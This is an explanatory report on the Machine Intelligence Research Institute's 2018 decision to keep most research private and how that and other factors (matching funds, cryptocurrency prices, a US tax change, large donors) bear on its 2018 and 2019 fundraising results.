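# MIRI's 2018 and 2019 fundraisers and its policy of not publishing research by default

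## MIRI and its 2018 decision to keep research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent future artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It depends on donations and grants. On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research results private. Four days later it opened its year-end fundraiser, which ran until 31 December and raised about $950,000. The next fundraiser, in December 2019, raised about $600,000 against a goal of $1 million, and MIRI did not hold another until December 2025. The privacy policy is one of several possible explanations for the 2019 shortfall.

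### What MIRI worked on

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. MIRI (2019) said it wanted to understand how to reliably "aim" future general-purpose AI at known goals. Its staff worried mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly all the mental work humans can. They expected such a machine to be very powerful and hard to correct. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the institute took up the alignment problem around 2003, after its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped believing that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky was still one of its leading thinkers in 2018, and Nate Soares had been executive director since June 2015.

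Most of MIRI's published technical work belonged to a programme called Agent Foundations, after a 2014 research agenda. Textbook theories of rational choice treat the agent as something outside its world, like a chess player looking down at the board. A real machine is inside the world and much smaller than it, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. The programme's researchers wanted a mathematical account of how a machine in that position should reason. One result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

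MIRI acknowledged that this work did not show how to build a safe AI. Its purpose was "deconfusion", which Nate Soares (2018) described in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* as getting to where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused about the concept, and Soares thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were too. A student today can avoid that confusion because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. Soares believed that concepts such as "optimization" were still confused in this way, and that nobody could aim a powerful AI precisely while thinking in such terms.

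In 2017 MIRI began a second line of work in private. That April, in *2017 Updates and Strategy*, it told supporters that it would explore some "very preliminary" directions and keep them out of public view at least until late 2017. MIRI did not know whether the results might also help others build AGI sooner, and it wanted to spare researchers from weighing that danger each time they found something. It did think, though, that the benefits of writing papers would often outweigh the researchers' time. By November 2018, Soares was giving the effort of exposition as a reason for the new policy of not publishing by default.

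In December 2017, MIRI (2017) announced in its year-end appeal that it would put more effort into trying out ideas in working software. It hoped to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and had already hired the first two. MIRI warned in a footnote that most things tried in such experiments do not work.

Soares gave the fullest public description of the research in the November 2018 post, but he described only its general themes. The most ambitious was to find new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard method of training neural networks, in which a computer adjusts millions of internal numbers in small steps to reduce the network's errors. The resulting networks are hard to understand, and MIRI wanted a method that would be equally general but transparent by design. Its researchers were also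 looking for pieces of thinking that could be made understandable without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and were putting some deeper alignment problems into software for the first time. They wrote much of the code in the programming language Haskell. Soares called the work "blue sky" and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in it. He was still hopeful, and thought that good engineers could speed it up in a way that they could never have sped up Agent Foundations.

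### The rule and the reasons for it

MIRI had normally published its work, but under the new policy its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares wrote that "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only". MIRI would make exceptions only by deliberate choice, usually because it expected releasing a result to have some specific benefit to safety.

As written, the rule covered most results from any programme, but in practice it mainly affected the software-based research. When the fundraiser opened four days later, MIRI (2018) tied the policy to the new research directions and listed recent public work on Agent Foundations, including Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of the ways a measure goes wrong once someone optimizes for it. Donors that winter could still read new MIRI research, but not the research MIRI was expanding.

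The secrecy was also not entirely new. In a review of 2017 published the same month, MIRI (2018) said it had been "increasingly adopting" nondisclosure since early 2017. This makes it harder to compare donations before and after the rule, because the record 2017 fundraiser, which raised about $2.5 million from 358 donors by MIRI's count, came eight months after MIRI first told the public that part of its research would be private.

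Soares said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person. The underlying reason was urgency. MIRI's staff saw AGI as a likely cause of human extinction or something as bad, did not know how long they had, and found the recent pace of machine learning alarming. Many other groups were already trying to persuade AI researchers to take the danger seriously. Soares thought MIRI was better suited to the research itself, and that the research would go faster if nobody had to defend half-formed intuitions to a wide audience.

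Soares also thought outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's current output to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages of observations on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists did well to skip the notebooks and wait for Maxwell. Working AI researchers were not using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood what the papers were for. Soares conceded that the few outside researchers who cared about the same problems would lose something real.

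MIRI's next reason was that researchers who expect to publish their findings tend to "flinch away" from potentially dangerous ideas before having them. MIRI had tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone understood that nothing said would be shared outside, and participants reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. The new rule let researchers have an insight and share it with colleagues before worrying about publication. The evidence for this reason is thin, since it consists of impressions from people who already believed in the approach, with no comparison of what they produced in open and closed settings.

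The danger is that alignment research might also advance AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Soares explained this with two pieces of mathematics.

The harmless case is interval arithmetic. An ordinary computer calculation rounds its answers, so it gives the square root of 2 as a single number with a small error that the user does not see. Interval arithmetic instead keeps a lower and an upper bound, which for the square root of 2 are 1.414 and 1.415 to three decimals. Squaring both bounds gives about 1.9994 and 2.0022, a range that is certain to contain 2. The user gains a guarantee about the size of the error, but the calculation gets no faster, so the invention poses no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which neural networks run. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were of this kind, it ought to spread them as widely as possible.

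Soares worried that a successful theory of alignment might turn out to be like probability theory, which contributed to machine learning indirectly. Probability theory alone cannot pick out the cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a network that does so while hardly thinking about probability. Yet probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still shape how researchers think about it. Someone who wanted to delay image recognition would have been mistaken to publish probability theory, but could not have known this from the theory itself. Soares thought no one could tell in advance whether an alignment theory would have a similar effect, because it is hard to know which ideas will follow from an insight five or ten years later. MIRI therefore preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

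The fear that publishing would help capabilities matters most if AGI is far off. Soares granted that if existing deep learning methods were already close to AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence capabilities and publishing would be less dangerous, but he was unwilling to adopt a policy that was safe only in that case. The appeal to haste is strongest if AGI is near, so a reader could reject one argument and keep the other. MIRI's own record gave the fear modest support at best. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that MIRI had anxiously checked logical induction for danger before releasing it, although the result involved "no practical engineering at all". Soares allowed that such worries might look "paranoid or silly" afterwards, but argued that the checking should come after colleagues had shared the idea among themselves.

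### The costs Soares expected

Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. Researchers elsewhere would no longer benefit from its insights as they arose. It would get less useful criticism from visitors and remote colleagues. Keeping secrets would create social strain and paperwork. MIRI would also have more trouble raising money, since potential donors would see less of the research and struggle to tell whether it was "worth supporting".

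MIRI planned to offset some of the policy's harm to recruiting, and Soares was not very worried that it would slow outside researchers. He thought MIRI would probably bear the policy's other drawbacks in full, including the harm to fundraising, but he still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research on balance.

He wrote that these same drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but that outreach no longer seemed to be what MIRI did best and money seemed "less of a bottleneck than it used to", though still something of one. When the drive opened on 26 November, MIRI put its reserves at about a year and a half of spending. With reserves that large, it could risk confusing some donors for a while. The decision makes more sense if MIRI expected to lose some donations and accepted that than if it overlooked how donors would react.

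Soares made his prediction about donors before the next two fundraisers, which counts in its favour because he could not have invented it to excuse a bad result. But he gave no figure or date, and he named no donor who had said the policy would put them off. A small loss would have fitted the prediction as well as a large one. The prediction explains how secrecy could reduce giving, but estimating the size of any effect requires other evidence.

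### First reactions

The announcement went against common practice in AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, described strong norms of open sharing among AI researchers and a growing worry about misuse that had led some of them to question those norms. In August 2018, before the announcement, the news site Axios reported in *Computer science's public safety question* that some experts doubted whether computer scientists should keep publishing potentially harmful findings by default.

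Axios returned to the subject within a week of MIRI's post. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all of its findings, and the most extreme case Axios had seen. The headline overstates the change, since MIRI continued to publish work on Agent Foundations. Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the step seemed useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. He was interested in the results of the experiment but did not endorse the policy.

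Clark (2018) was warmer in his newsletter, *Import AI*, writing that secrecy was "not so crazy" and that many AI researchers were privately considering when to withhold work. OpenAI had already said in its April 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. Clark repeated MIRI's warning that funding might become harder to get, but observed that gifts from people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency in 2017 had allowed MIRI to plan for the long term.

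The discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many of MIRI's readers gather, began with *On MIRI's new research directions*, a link Bensinger (2018) posted on the day of the announcement. Ben Pace found the policy sensible for a group that needed to concentrate, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on what he had learned from three years of working alone. Pace also called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment research. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where specialists avoid discussing defences in public in case they give someone ideas. He agreed that not being free to say what one thinks has real drawbacks.

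Another commenter, Donald Hobson, pointed to people who might join MIRI in five years and were preparing by reading its work. He suggested that MIRI put even rough notes online once it was confident they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, expected it to be frustrating to rediscover what MIRI already knew, but accepted that the policy might be beneficial. None of the twelve comments discussed the policy's effect on donations, but this means little because a moderator noted there that the forum preferred to keep appeals for money off its front page.

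Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research in a regular newsletter, thought that keeping work unpublished by default seemed reasonable given MIRI's outlook, though he had not considered it at length. He could not judge the research itself because the post contained too little technical detail, and donors deciding whether to give had no more information than he did.

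## What the two drives raised, and from whom

The table below compares the first two drives after the new policy with the record drive of 2017. The 2018 and 2019 figures come mainly from MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* and *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (February 2020). The totals include matching funds, which sponsors, employers or online platforms add in proportion to what donors give.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
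|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million | $500,000 and $1.2 million | $1 million |
| Total raised | $2,504,625 | $951,817 | $601,120 |
| Donors, by MIRI's count | 358 | 348 | 259 |
| Share in cryptocurrency | 66% | about 6% | not published |
| Matching funds | $300,000 from poker players, plus employers' money | about 37%, or $352,000 | $45,915 from Facebook, plus employers' money |
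| Largest gifts | $763,970 and $367,575 | not published | two above $50,000, none above $100,000 |

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, made the largest gift of 2017 in ether, the network's currency. Christian Calderon, a cryptocurrency enthusiast, gave $367,575 in bitcoin. MIRI also received $100,000 that month from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another nonprofit, and $631,595 from 42 donors who each gave between $5,000 and $50,000.

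MIRI's pages give slightly different figures for 2018, but the gap is about half a percent and doesn't affect anything below. Its 2019 review put the 2018 drive at $947,000, which matches the final progress bar on the fundraiser page, $946,981 from 345 donors. The 2019 donor count is a bigger problem. MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person, and it had significantly more of them than in earlier years, perhaps because of new privacy laws in Europe and California. The fall from 348 donors to 259 therefore overstates the decline, and MIRI did not say by how much.

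### How MIRI set the targets

MIRI set its fundraising targets differently each year. In 2017, it calculated what it would need to keep a year and a half of spending in reserve while it hired. It assumed that about a third of the donations it would receive before 2019 would arrive during the drive. It included the grants it expected but left out large surprise gifts, because it thought it unwise to count on them. Such gifts did arrive, and the drive raised twice its top target.

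In 2018, MIRI's rule was to raise enough in one year to pay for the next. It had taken in about $4.3 million by 25 November and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, so its first target was the $500,000 difference (MIRI, 2018). The second target, $1.2 million, would bring the total to $5.5 million, the top of its estimated range for 2019 spending.

By December 2019, MIRI's aim was to begin the next year with enough cash for 1.25 to 1.5 years. MIRI (2019) budgeted $6.8 million for 2020 and said that $1 million from the drive would provide those reserves. When a reader asked online whether any large grants were on the way, MIRI (2019) replied that it had already counted every grant it was confident of receiving.

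Missing the 2019 goal is therefore weaker evidence of trouble than it sounds. The 2018 drive, which MIRI called a success, would also have missed a $1 million goal, and the 2019 drive would have passed the first target of 2018. The $398,880 shortfall equaled about three weeks of MIRI's 2020 budget. MIRI started that year with enough reserves for 1.2 to 1.4 years, just below the range it wanted, and said it could still pursue most of its growth plans. The drop of about $351,000 from the 2018 drive to the 2019 drive does need explaining.

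### The matching schemes of 2018

Four kinds of matching contributed to the 2018 total. WeTrust Spring, a platform for giving in cryptocurrency, ran the most unusual one. Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Donation Platform WeTrust Spring Offers Matching Campaign Through Giving Tuesday* (2018) reported that WeTrust would match up to $100,000 in ether. WeTrust divided the money by a method called Liberal Radicalism, which Buterin had devised with the economists Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig. The method was designed to reward a charity for the number of its donors as well as the size of their gifts.

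In the basic form of the model, one takes the square root of each gift, adds the roots and squares the sum to get what the charity should receive. A single $100 gift has a root of 10, which squares back to $100, so the charity gets no match. If four people give $25 each, the roots of 5 add up to 20, which squares to $400, so the charity gets a $300 match. WeTrust used its own version, and some MIRI supporters put effort into working out how the smallest permitted gift, 0.1 ether, could earn a 450% match. MIRI came first among 18 charities, with 64 qualifying gifts against 22 for the runner-up. It took more than 91% of the matching money but received only about $31,000 from the whole campaign.

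Facebook and PayPal offered a much larger matching pool on Giving Tuesday, the Tuesday after U.S. Thanksgiving. They would match the first $7 million that Facebook users gave to American nonprofits from 5 a.m. Pacific time, up to $20,000 per donor and $250,000 per charity. The pool ran out within 16 seconds. By then, 11 MIRI donors had completed 20 donations, which earned $40,072 in matching funds.

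MIRI gained most from the Double Up Drive, a campaign organised by the professional poker player Dan Smith and other players. Aaron Merchak, one of the sponsors, backed a $200,000 fund for MIRI and one other charity, Raising for Effective Giving, which administered the campaign. Other sponsors added money during December. When the whole pool ran out a day early, Martin Crowley offered to match everything donors gave in the remaining hours. MIRI received $229,000 from the drive. Its supporters' employers added a little over $62,000 through their own schemes.

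These four sums add up to $362,000, about $10,000 more than 37% of the total. The most likely reason is that the WeTrust figure includes the donors' own 147.751 ether, worth roughly $17,000 at late-November prices.

### The drives within MIRI's yearly accounts

The year-end drive supplied less than a fifth of MIRI's income in 2018. MIRI reported income of just over $5.1 million that year and spending of just over $3.75 million. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker and MIRI's main institutional funder, gave $1.4 million. Outside the drive, an anonymous investor in Canada gave ether worth $1.02 million, which was then the largest gift MIRI had received from an individual.

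MIRI had expected to spend between $4.4 million and $5.5 million in 2019 but spent about $6 million. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, attributed most of the growth in spending since 2017 to a doubling of the staff. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show that MIRI ran its first deficit since 2011 that year, with revenue of $4.76 million and expenses of $6.05 million.

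The filings also show that contributions fell by about $970,000 from 2018 to 2019. The drop between the two drives accounts for a little over a third of that decline, and the Canadian investor's gift was larger than all of it. The filings do not exactly match MIRI's own totals, and they list its 2018 revenue as $5.71 million.

### MIRI's eight explanations

In its review of the 2019 drive, MIRI listed eight explanations it considered plausible for why it had raised less than in 2017 and 2018. It said that several could be true together and that "we don't know the relative strength of these factors".

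1. Cryptocurrency, and ether especially, was worth much less than in 2017. Some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better price.
2. The nondisclosure policy made giving harder for some donors, who either disagreed with it or felt unable to judge the research.
3. Changes to American tax law in 2018 had led some supporters to alter the size and timing of their gifts.
4. The 2019 drive had one matching scheme that brought in money MIRI would not otherwise have received, compared with three in 2018.
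5. MIRI had grown so much that some donors may have expected an extra dollar to achieve less there than elsewhere.
6. The drives depended on one to four large donors a year, so a bad year could happen by chance.
7. Some supporters who had been "earning to give", taking well-paid jobs in order to donate, had moved into direct work on the problems they cared about.
8. MIRI had tended to advise donors that giving now was better than giving later, which may have drawn gifts forward into 2017 and 2018.

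MIRI's accounts allow at least a rough test of the explanations about cryptocurrency, matching and large donors. Testing the others would require knowing what donors were thinking, or having evidence from outside MIRI.

### Cryptocurrency

The price of cryptocurrency explains much of the fall from 2017 to 2018. Cryptocurrency made up 66% of the 2017 total, or about $1.65 million, which leaves $0.85 million in ordinary money. In 2018 it made up about 6%, or $0.06 million, which leaves $0.89 million. Cryptocurrency donations therefore fell by slightly more than the total did.

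However, that rise came from matching. The poker players paid their $300,000 match in cryptocurrency in 2017, while nearly all the matching funds in 2018 were in ordinary money. Excluding matching funds, donors gave about $560,000 in ordinary money in 2018. The 2017 figure is roughly $750,000, after also excluding the $100,000 or so that MIRI linked to employers' schemes that December. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's grant could account for about half of the difference. The rest is a modest decline in ordinary giving in the first drive after the policy, which cryptocurrency prices do not directly explain.

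Prices are a much worse explanation for the fall from 2018 to 2019. Ether was trading above $700 at the end of December 2017, according to CoinDesk's *What DAO?* (2017). The Next Web's *Shorting Ethereum before Q4 2019 would've been a good idea* (2020) reported that ether spent a significant part of December 2018 below $100 but mostly traded at $120 or more in December 2019. Donors with ether to give were therefore slightly better off during the 2019 drive, even though it raised less.

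The 2018 drive also raised only about $57,000 in cryptocurrency, so losing all of it would have accounted for just a sixth of the fall in 2019. MIRI's own comparison was with 2017. It reported that some donors were waiting for a better price, which is believable because it received very large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, after prices had risen. But those donors had at least as much reason to wait in December 2018.

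### Matching

Matching fits the fall from 2018 to 2019 far better. MIRI did not publish how much employers added in 2019, so the table below compares the two years twice, first assuming employers added nothing in 2019 and then assuming they added $62,000, as in 2018. Direct gifts are the donors' own contributions.

| | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $951,800 | $601,100 | −$350,700 |
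| Matching, with no employer money in 2019 | $352,200 | $45,900 | −$306,300 |
| Direct gifts on that assumption | $599,600 | $555,200 | −$44,400 |
| Matching, with $62,000 from employers in 2019 | $352,200 | $107,900 | −$244,300 |
| Direct gifts on that assumption | $599,600 | $493,200 | −$106,400 |

The 37% is rounded, so the 2018 sums could be off by about $5,000. On either assumption, a fall in matching funds accounts for most of the drop in the total, between 70% and 87% of it. Direct gifts fell by between 7% and 18%, much less than the total's 37%.

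The main loss was the Double Up Drive, whose $229,000 equals about two thirds of the decline. MIRI had no scheme of that size in 2019. Facebook did not cause the decline, as it offered the same $7 million in matching funds in 2019. It did cut the limit per charity from $250,000 to $100,000, according to the volunteer group EA Giving Tuesday, but MIRI came nowhere near the new limit. MIRI's *Giving Tuesday 2019* (2019) had urged supporters to aim for the full $100,000 and advised them to synchronise their clocks and open several browser tabs. Supporters gave $77,325 that day and earned $45,915 in matching funds, slightly more than in 2018.

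These sums show which sources account for the fall, but not what MIRI would have raised had the poker players matched gifts again. Some supporters may have given in 2018 because a sponsor would double their money. If so, losing the sponsor also cost MIRI some direct gifts, and matching explains even more of the fall than the table suggests. Supporters who had planned to give in 2019 may also have given in December 2018 to get the match, which would have raised the 2018 total at the expense of 2019's.

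There is only indirect evidence on whether MIRI's 2018 drive brought forward gifts that donors would otherwise have made in 2019. EA Giving Tuesday, which helped donors to MIRI and many other charities compete for Facebook's matching money in 2018, later asked them whether the match had led them to give more. They said they would have given all but 12% of the money in 2018 or 2019 anyway, though the organisers considered the figure highly uncertain. If it is roughly right, the match created few new gifts but could still have moved many from one year to the other. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) found that major fundraising appeals increased gifts to the charity making the appeal, with no later fall to cancel the gain. Gifts to other charities also came earlier and then dropped. An appeal is different from a match, but the result is some evidence that MIRI's 2018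 drive did not just bring gifts forward from 2019.

Another difficulty is that sponsors are donors too. In *Facebook Donation Match*, the blogger jefftk (2018) pointed out that when someone offers to double a donation, the charity often ends up no richer than if the donor had given without the offer. Facebook's pool was an exception, since money that one charity failed to claim went to another. If Merchak would have supported MIRI anyway, part of the $229,000 was in effect an ordinary large gift. MIRI didn't explain why it had no such sponsor in 2019. If a sponsor had lost confidence in MIRI because of the secrecy, the accounts would show this as a loss of matching funds.

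### Large donors and chance

Buterin and Calderon together gave 45% of the 2017 total. Halfway through that drive, MIRI (2017) reported that cryptocurrency made up 76% of the money so far, but only 48% without Calderon's gift. A gift the size of Buterin's would have taken the 2019 drive to about $1.37 million, well past its goal. The loss of one or two large gifts could therefore explain a fall of $351,000, without a cause that affected donors in general.

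But smaller gifts had also declined since 2017, when 117 donors gave between $500 and $50,000 each, totaling $745,151. In 2019 the two largest gifts came to at least $100,000 and Facebook added $45,915, leaving at most $455,000 from everyone else, including other employers. Smaller gifts therefore totaled at least $290,000 less than in 2017, a drop that bad luck with the largest donors cannot explain. Some of the 2017 donors may have been giving away profits from that year's cryptocurrency boom, so the comparison probably exaggerates the loss of support. MIRI did not publish a similar breakdown for 2018, so the same comparison cannot be made for the fall between the 2018 and 2019 drives.

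Attributing the lack of large gifts to chance also assumes that potential donors had reasons for not giving that were unrelated to one another. MIRI said that a fair number of its large donors gave only once or sporadically, which makes an unlucky year quite likely. But the totals would look the same if two or three of them had not given because they could no longer see the research.

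## What donors, reviewers and tax data say about the shortfall

Some donors told Colm Ó Riain, who handled MIRI's fundraising, why they had given less, which MIRI's accounts don't show. In MIRI's review of the 2019 drive, he wrote that "several donors" had said they disagreed with the nondisclosure policy, lacked the data to compare MIRI with other charities, or both. Donors who disagreed with the policy would probably return only if MIRI changed it, but evidence other than papers might have satisfied those who only lacked data.

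Ó Riain said only "several" and gave no sums. His account omits donors who stopped without telling him, and some who complained may have kept giving a little. Direct gifts fell by roughly $44,000 to $106,000 between the 2018 and 2019 fundraisers. Losing two or three committed supporters could explain a drop of that size, but his account is not detailed enough to check whether it did.

### A regular donor who stopped

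Ó Riain also directed readers to a 2019 review of alignment research in which a donor writing as Larks prominently raised the same objections. Every year from 2016, Larks compared what alignment charities had produced with what they had spent, to help other donors choose between them. He had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends on its staff and had given it money for many years.

Larks wrote his 2018 review in December, while the first drive was under way, and found the new policy very awkward to deal with. He accepted that some safety research might be too dangerous to publish. If donors refused to pay for it, researchers would have a reason to reveal dangerous findings to get funded. But if donors paid anyone who said their work was important and had to stay secret, charlatans could take advantage of them.

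Larks could not tell much from silence alone. A group might publish nothing because its results were dangerous, because it had failed to produce anything publishable, because it was fooling itself that it had exciting secrets, or because it had misconduct to hide. He did not accuse MIRI of failure, self-deception or misconduct. In 2019 he added that its researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in what they were doing, but talented teams had spent years on pointless work in isolation before. He also worried that hiding the best research would make the whole field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

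Larks considered whether donors could rely on researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted completely, but he thought MIRI, like many other organisations, fell short of that standard. More practically, he suggested that large donors could read the private research and vouch for it to everyone else, though he did not know of MIRI having such an arrangement. This could have helped small donors who lacked data, provided that they trusted the large ones, but it would not have satisfied people who thought the policy was wrong.

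He published his giving decisions in rot13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. In 2018 he wrote that he could not in good faith give to MIRI that year because of its lack of disclosure. He added that it already had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation he covered, except perhaps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2019 he repeated the point about disclosure almost word for word and mentioned the budget again. In both years he chose to support the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

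Larks is the clearest case of a regular donor who stopped giving to MIRI because of its secrecy. He did not say how much he had been giving. He had stopped by the 2018 fundraiser, so his absence lowered both totals and cannot explain why MIRI raised less in 2019 than in 2018. It is more relevant to the decline from 2017. His reviews may have influenced other donors in either year, perhaps more in 2019, when the policy was better known, but no one measured this.

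### What MIRI offered instead of papers

In its December 2019 appeal, MIRI listed four main public write-ups from the year. The most substantial was "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper on how a trained AI system might itself become an optimizer with goals of its own. Its authors included Evan Hubinger, who had just joined MIRI, and people outside the organization. Another write-up was an argument for seeking approaches to alignment that work without modelling humans. The other two were a guide for new research groups and "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted. MIRI had first presented that paper in 2017, before the policy.

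MIRI also described in the appeal what several researchers were working on, but warned that these snapshots did not represent the organisation as a whole. The descriptions did not give donors enough information to judge the programme on which MIRI was spending much of its new money.

Soares reported that progress had been "slower than expected" but that he had a sense of "steady progress" and felt less confused each week. As an example, he described the kind of moment when researchers notice that order theory, the mathematics of ranking things, is the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems, which he did not name. He was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions. He had expected more exciting results by then, but predicted them "reasonably soon".

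Larks gave the report little weight. He thought charities rated their own progress differently mostly because some were more optimistic or sales-minded than others. He therefore discounted bad news as well as good, and did not count the slow year against MIRI. One reader objected that a fundraising appeal that admitted disappointment did not look like an attempt to mislead. That is a fair point about Soares's honesty, but he could have been honest and still misjudged whether his work was making progress.

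Bourgon answered questions for MIRI below the 2019 review, but they were about staff numbers, rent and salaries. The most direct answer on secrecy came from a MIRI-funded researcher speaking personally. The researcher agreed that donors could fairly judge MIRI by its public output alone, but saw no reason to rule MIRI out just because it also had private output. Donors already accept that part of a charity's budget goes on management, which produces nothing they can see. Judging MIRI by its public output was workable for donors but perhaps did not favour MIRI, because it meant weighing a few public papers against spending of about $6 million a year.

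Readers also disagreed about how much outside checking MIRI had lost. One long-time supporter wrote that hardly anyone had examined its work when it was public, and that he had always supported MIRI because he trusted how its leaders thought. Others recalled that Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of MIRI's earlier research but later made a substantial grant because it liked the logical induction paper. If they remembered correctly, a published result had once changed the mind of MIRI's largest institutional funder. Even if small donors seldom read the papers, some may have relied on people who did.

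### A fund that kept giving

In 2019 Larks also planned to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for a small group of managers to grant to projects intended to improve the distant future. Four months later the fund gave MIRI $100,000, so some of his money may have reached MIRI. This was the fund's third grant to MIRI since the policy began, and the managers published their reasons for each one.

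The first was $40,000, which the fund paid about a week after Soares's announcement. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) called the research described in MIRI's "recent update" one promising approach to alignment. That update was the post that set out the nondisclosure policy, but the fund managers' short explanation did not mention secrecy. They had rushed the round to finish before the year-end giving season, so the omission is weak evidence of how they viewed the policy. *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (2018) lists five authors, including Oliver Habryka and Helen Toner, who later explained their views of MIRI in more detail.

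Habryka recommended another $50,000 in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). His case rested largely on trust. MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status, which he took as strong evidence of integrity, so he expected them to often be right even when he could not understand "why their weird action is good". He also cited MIRI's existing funders and advisers, the quality of its staff and the logical induction result. Larks had considered whether he had a similar kind of trust in MIRI and decided he did not.

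Habryka kept the grant small for a different reason. MIRI's funding was already solid, and he thought extra money would achieve less there than elsewhere. In the same round he recommended $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops with MIRI, even though he had more doubts about its future. The center had skipped its fundraiser and might have had to let staff go without the grant. He remained unsure whether he was right to limit MIRI's grant.

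Toner explained the $100,000 grant to MIRI in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020). She called MIRI "a challenging organization to evaluate", partly because its public work did not fit into an existing discipline and it kept much of its research private. She still found enough evidence in the team's record, some recent hires and, above all, the acceptance of the decision theory paper. The published work that counted most for her dated from before the policy. MIRI could rely on that record for some time, but it would eventually need new public work.

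The fund's grants grew from $40,000 to $100,000 while the year-end drives shrank. The managers' reasons don't suggest that they had read MIRI's private research, so their support was not quite the vouching that Larks had in mind. But their grants do show that some informed donors would give despite the secrecy. The managers were also better placed to evaluate MIRI than most people giving to the drive, since assessing grants was their job and Habryka could judge the staff partly from personal contact.

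### The 2018 tax change

Americans can reduce their taxable income either by itemising, which means listing individual deductions such as gifts to charity, or by taking a fixed standard deduction. Itemising makes sense only when the listed deductions add up to more than the fixed amount. A 2017 law raised that amount for a married couple in 2018 from $13,000 to $24,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2019 Tax Filing Season (2018 Tax Year)*. The law left the deduction for charitable gifts basically unchanged, but far fewer people had a reason to claim it.

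A couple with $10,000 of other deductions who give $10,000 to charity each year would itemise $20,000 under the old standard deduction. Under the new one, they do better taking the standard $24,000, so their gift no longer lowers their tax. They can recover part of the benefit by giving $20,000 every second year and nothing in between, which is known as bunching. The table compares their deductions over two years, using the 2018 amounts for both.

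| | Old amount, $10,000 a year | New amount, $10,000 a year | New amount, $20,000 in the first year only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year deduction | $20,000 | $24,000 | $30,000 |
| Second-year deduction | $20,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $48,000 | $54,000 |
| Part of the total due to the gifts | $14,000 | $0 | $6,000 |

At a tax rate of 24%, bunching saves this couple $1,440 over the two years. The charity receives the same $20,000, but the couple gives nothing to its second fundraiser.

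Ó Riain wrote of "scale and timing" rather than bunching, so he was also describing people who gave less. He suggested that future drives might run across the new year. A couple could then give to one drive in January and the next in December, and claim both gifts in a single tax year, though he did not spell this out.

The share of tax returns with itemised deductions fell from 31% in 2017 to 11% in 2018, according to the Tax Policy Center (2020). Among people with incomes above $200,000, who probably included many of MIRI's larger donors, it fell from 93% to 52%, according to a second Tax Policy Center release (2020). The richest had less reason to stop itemising. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reproduced projections that 82% of people with incomes above $1 million would still itemise under the new law.

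The fall in giving itself is harder to measure. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Share of taxpayers claiming charitable deduction plunges* reported early tax data in which charitable deductions fell by 37%, from $147.3 billion to $93 billion. But those figures leave out people who stop itemising, even if they give as much as before. America Magazine (2019) reported a broader estimate from Giving USA, an annual survey of American philanthropy, in which individual giving fell from $295 billion in 2017 to $292 billion in 2018. Members of the research team wrote in The Conversation's *American giving lost some ground in 2018 amid tax changes* that this was a fall of 3.4% after inflation. A volatile stock market may have caused some of the fall.

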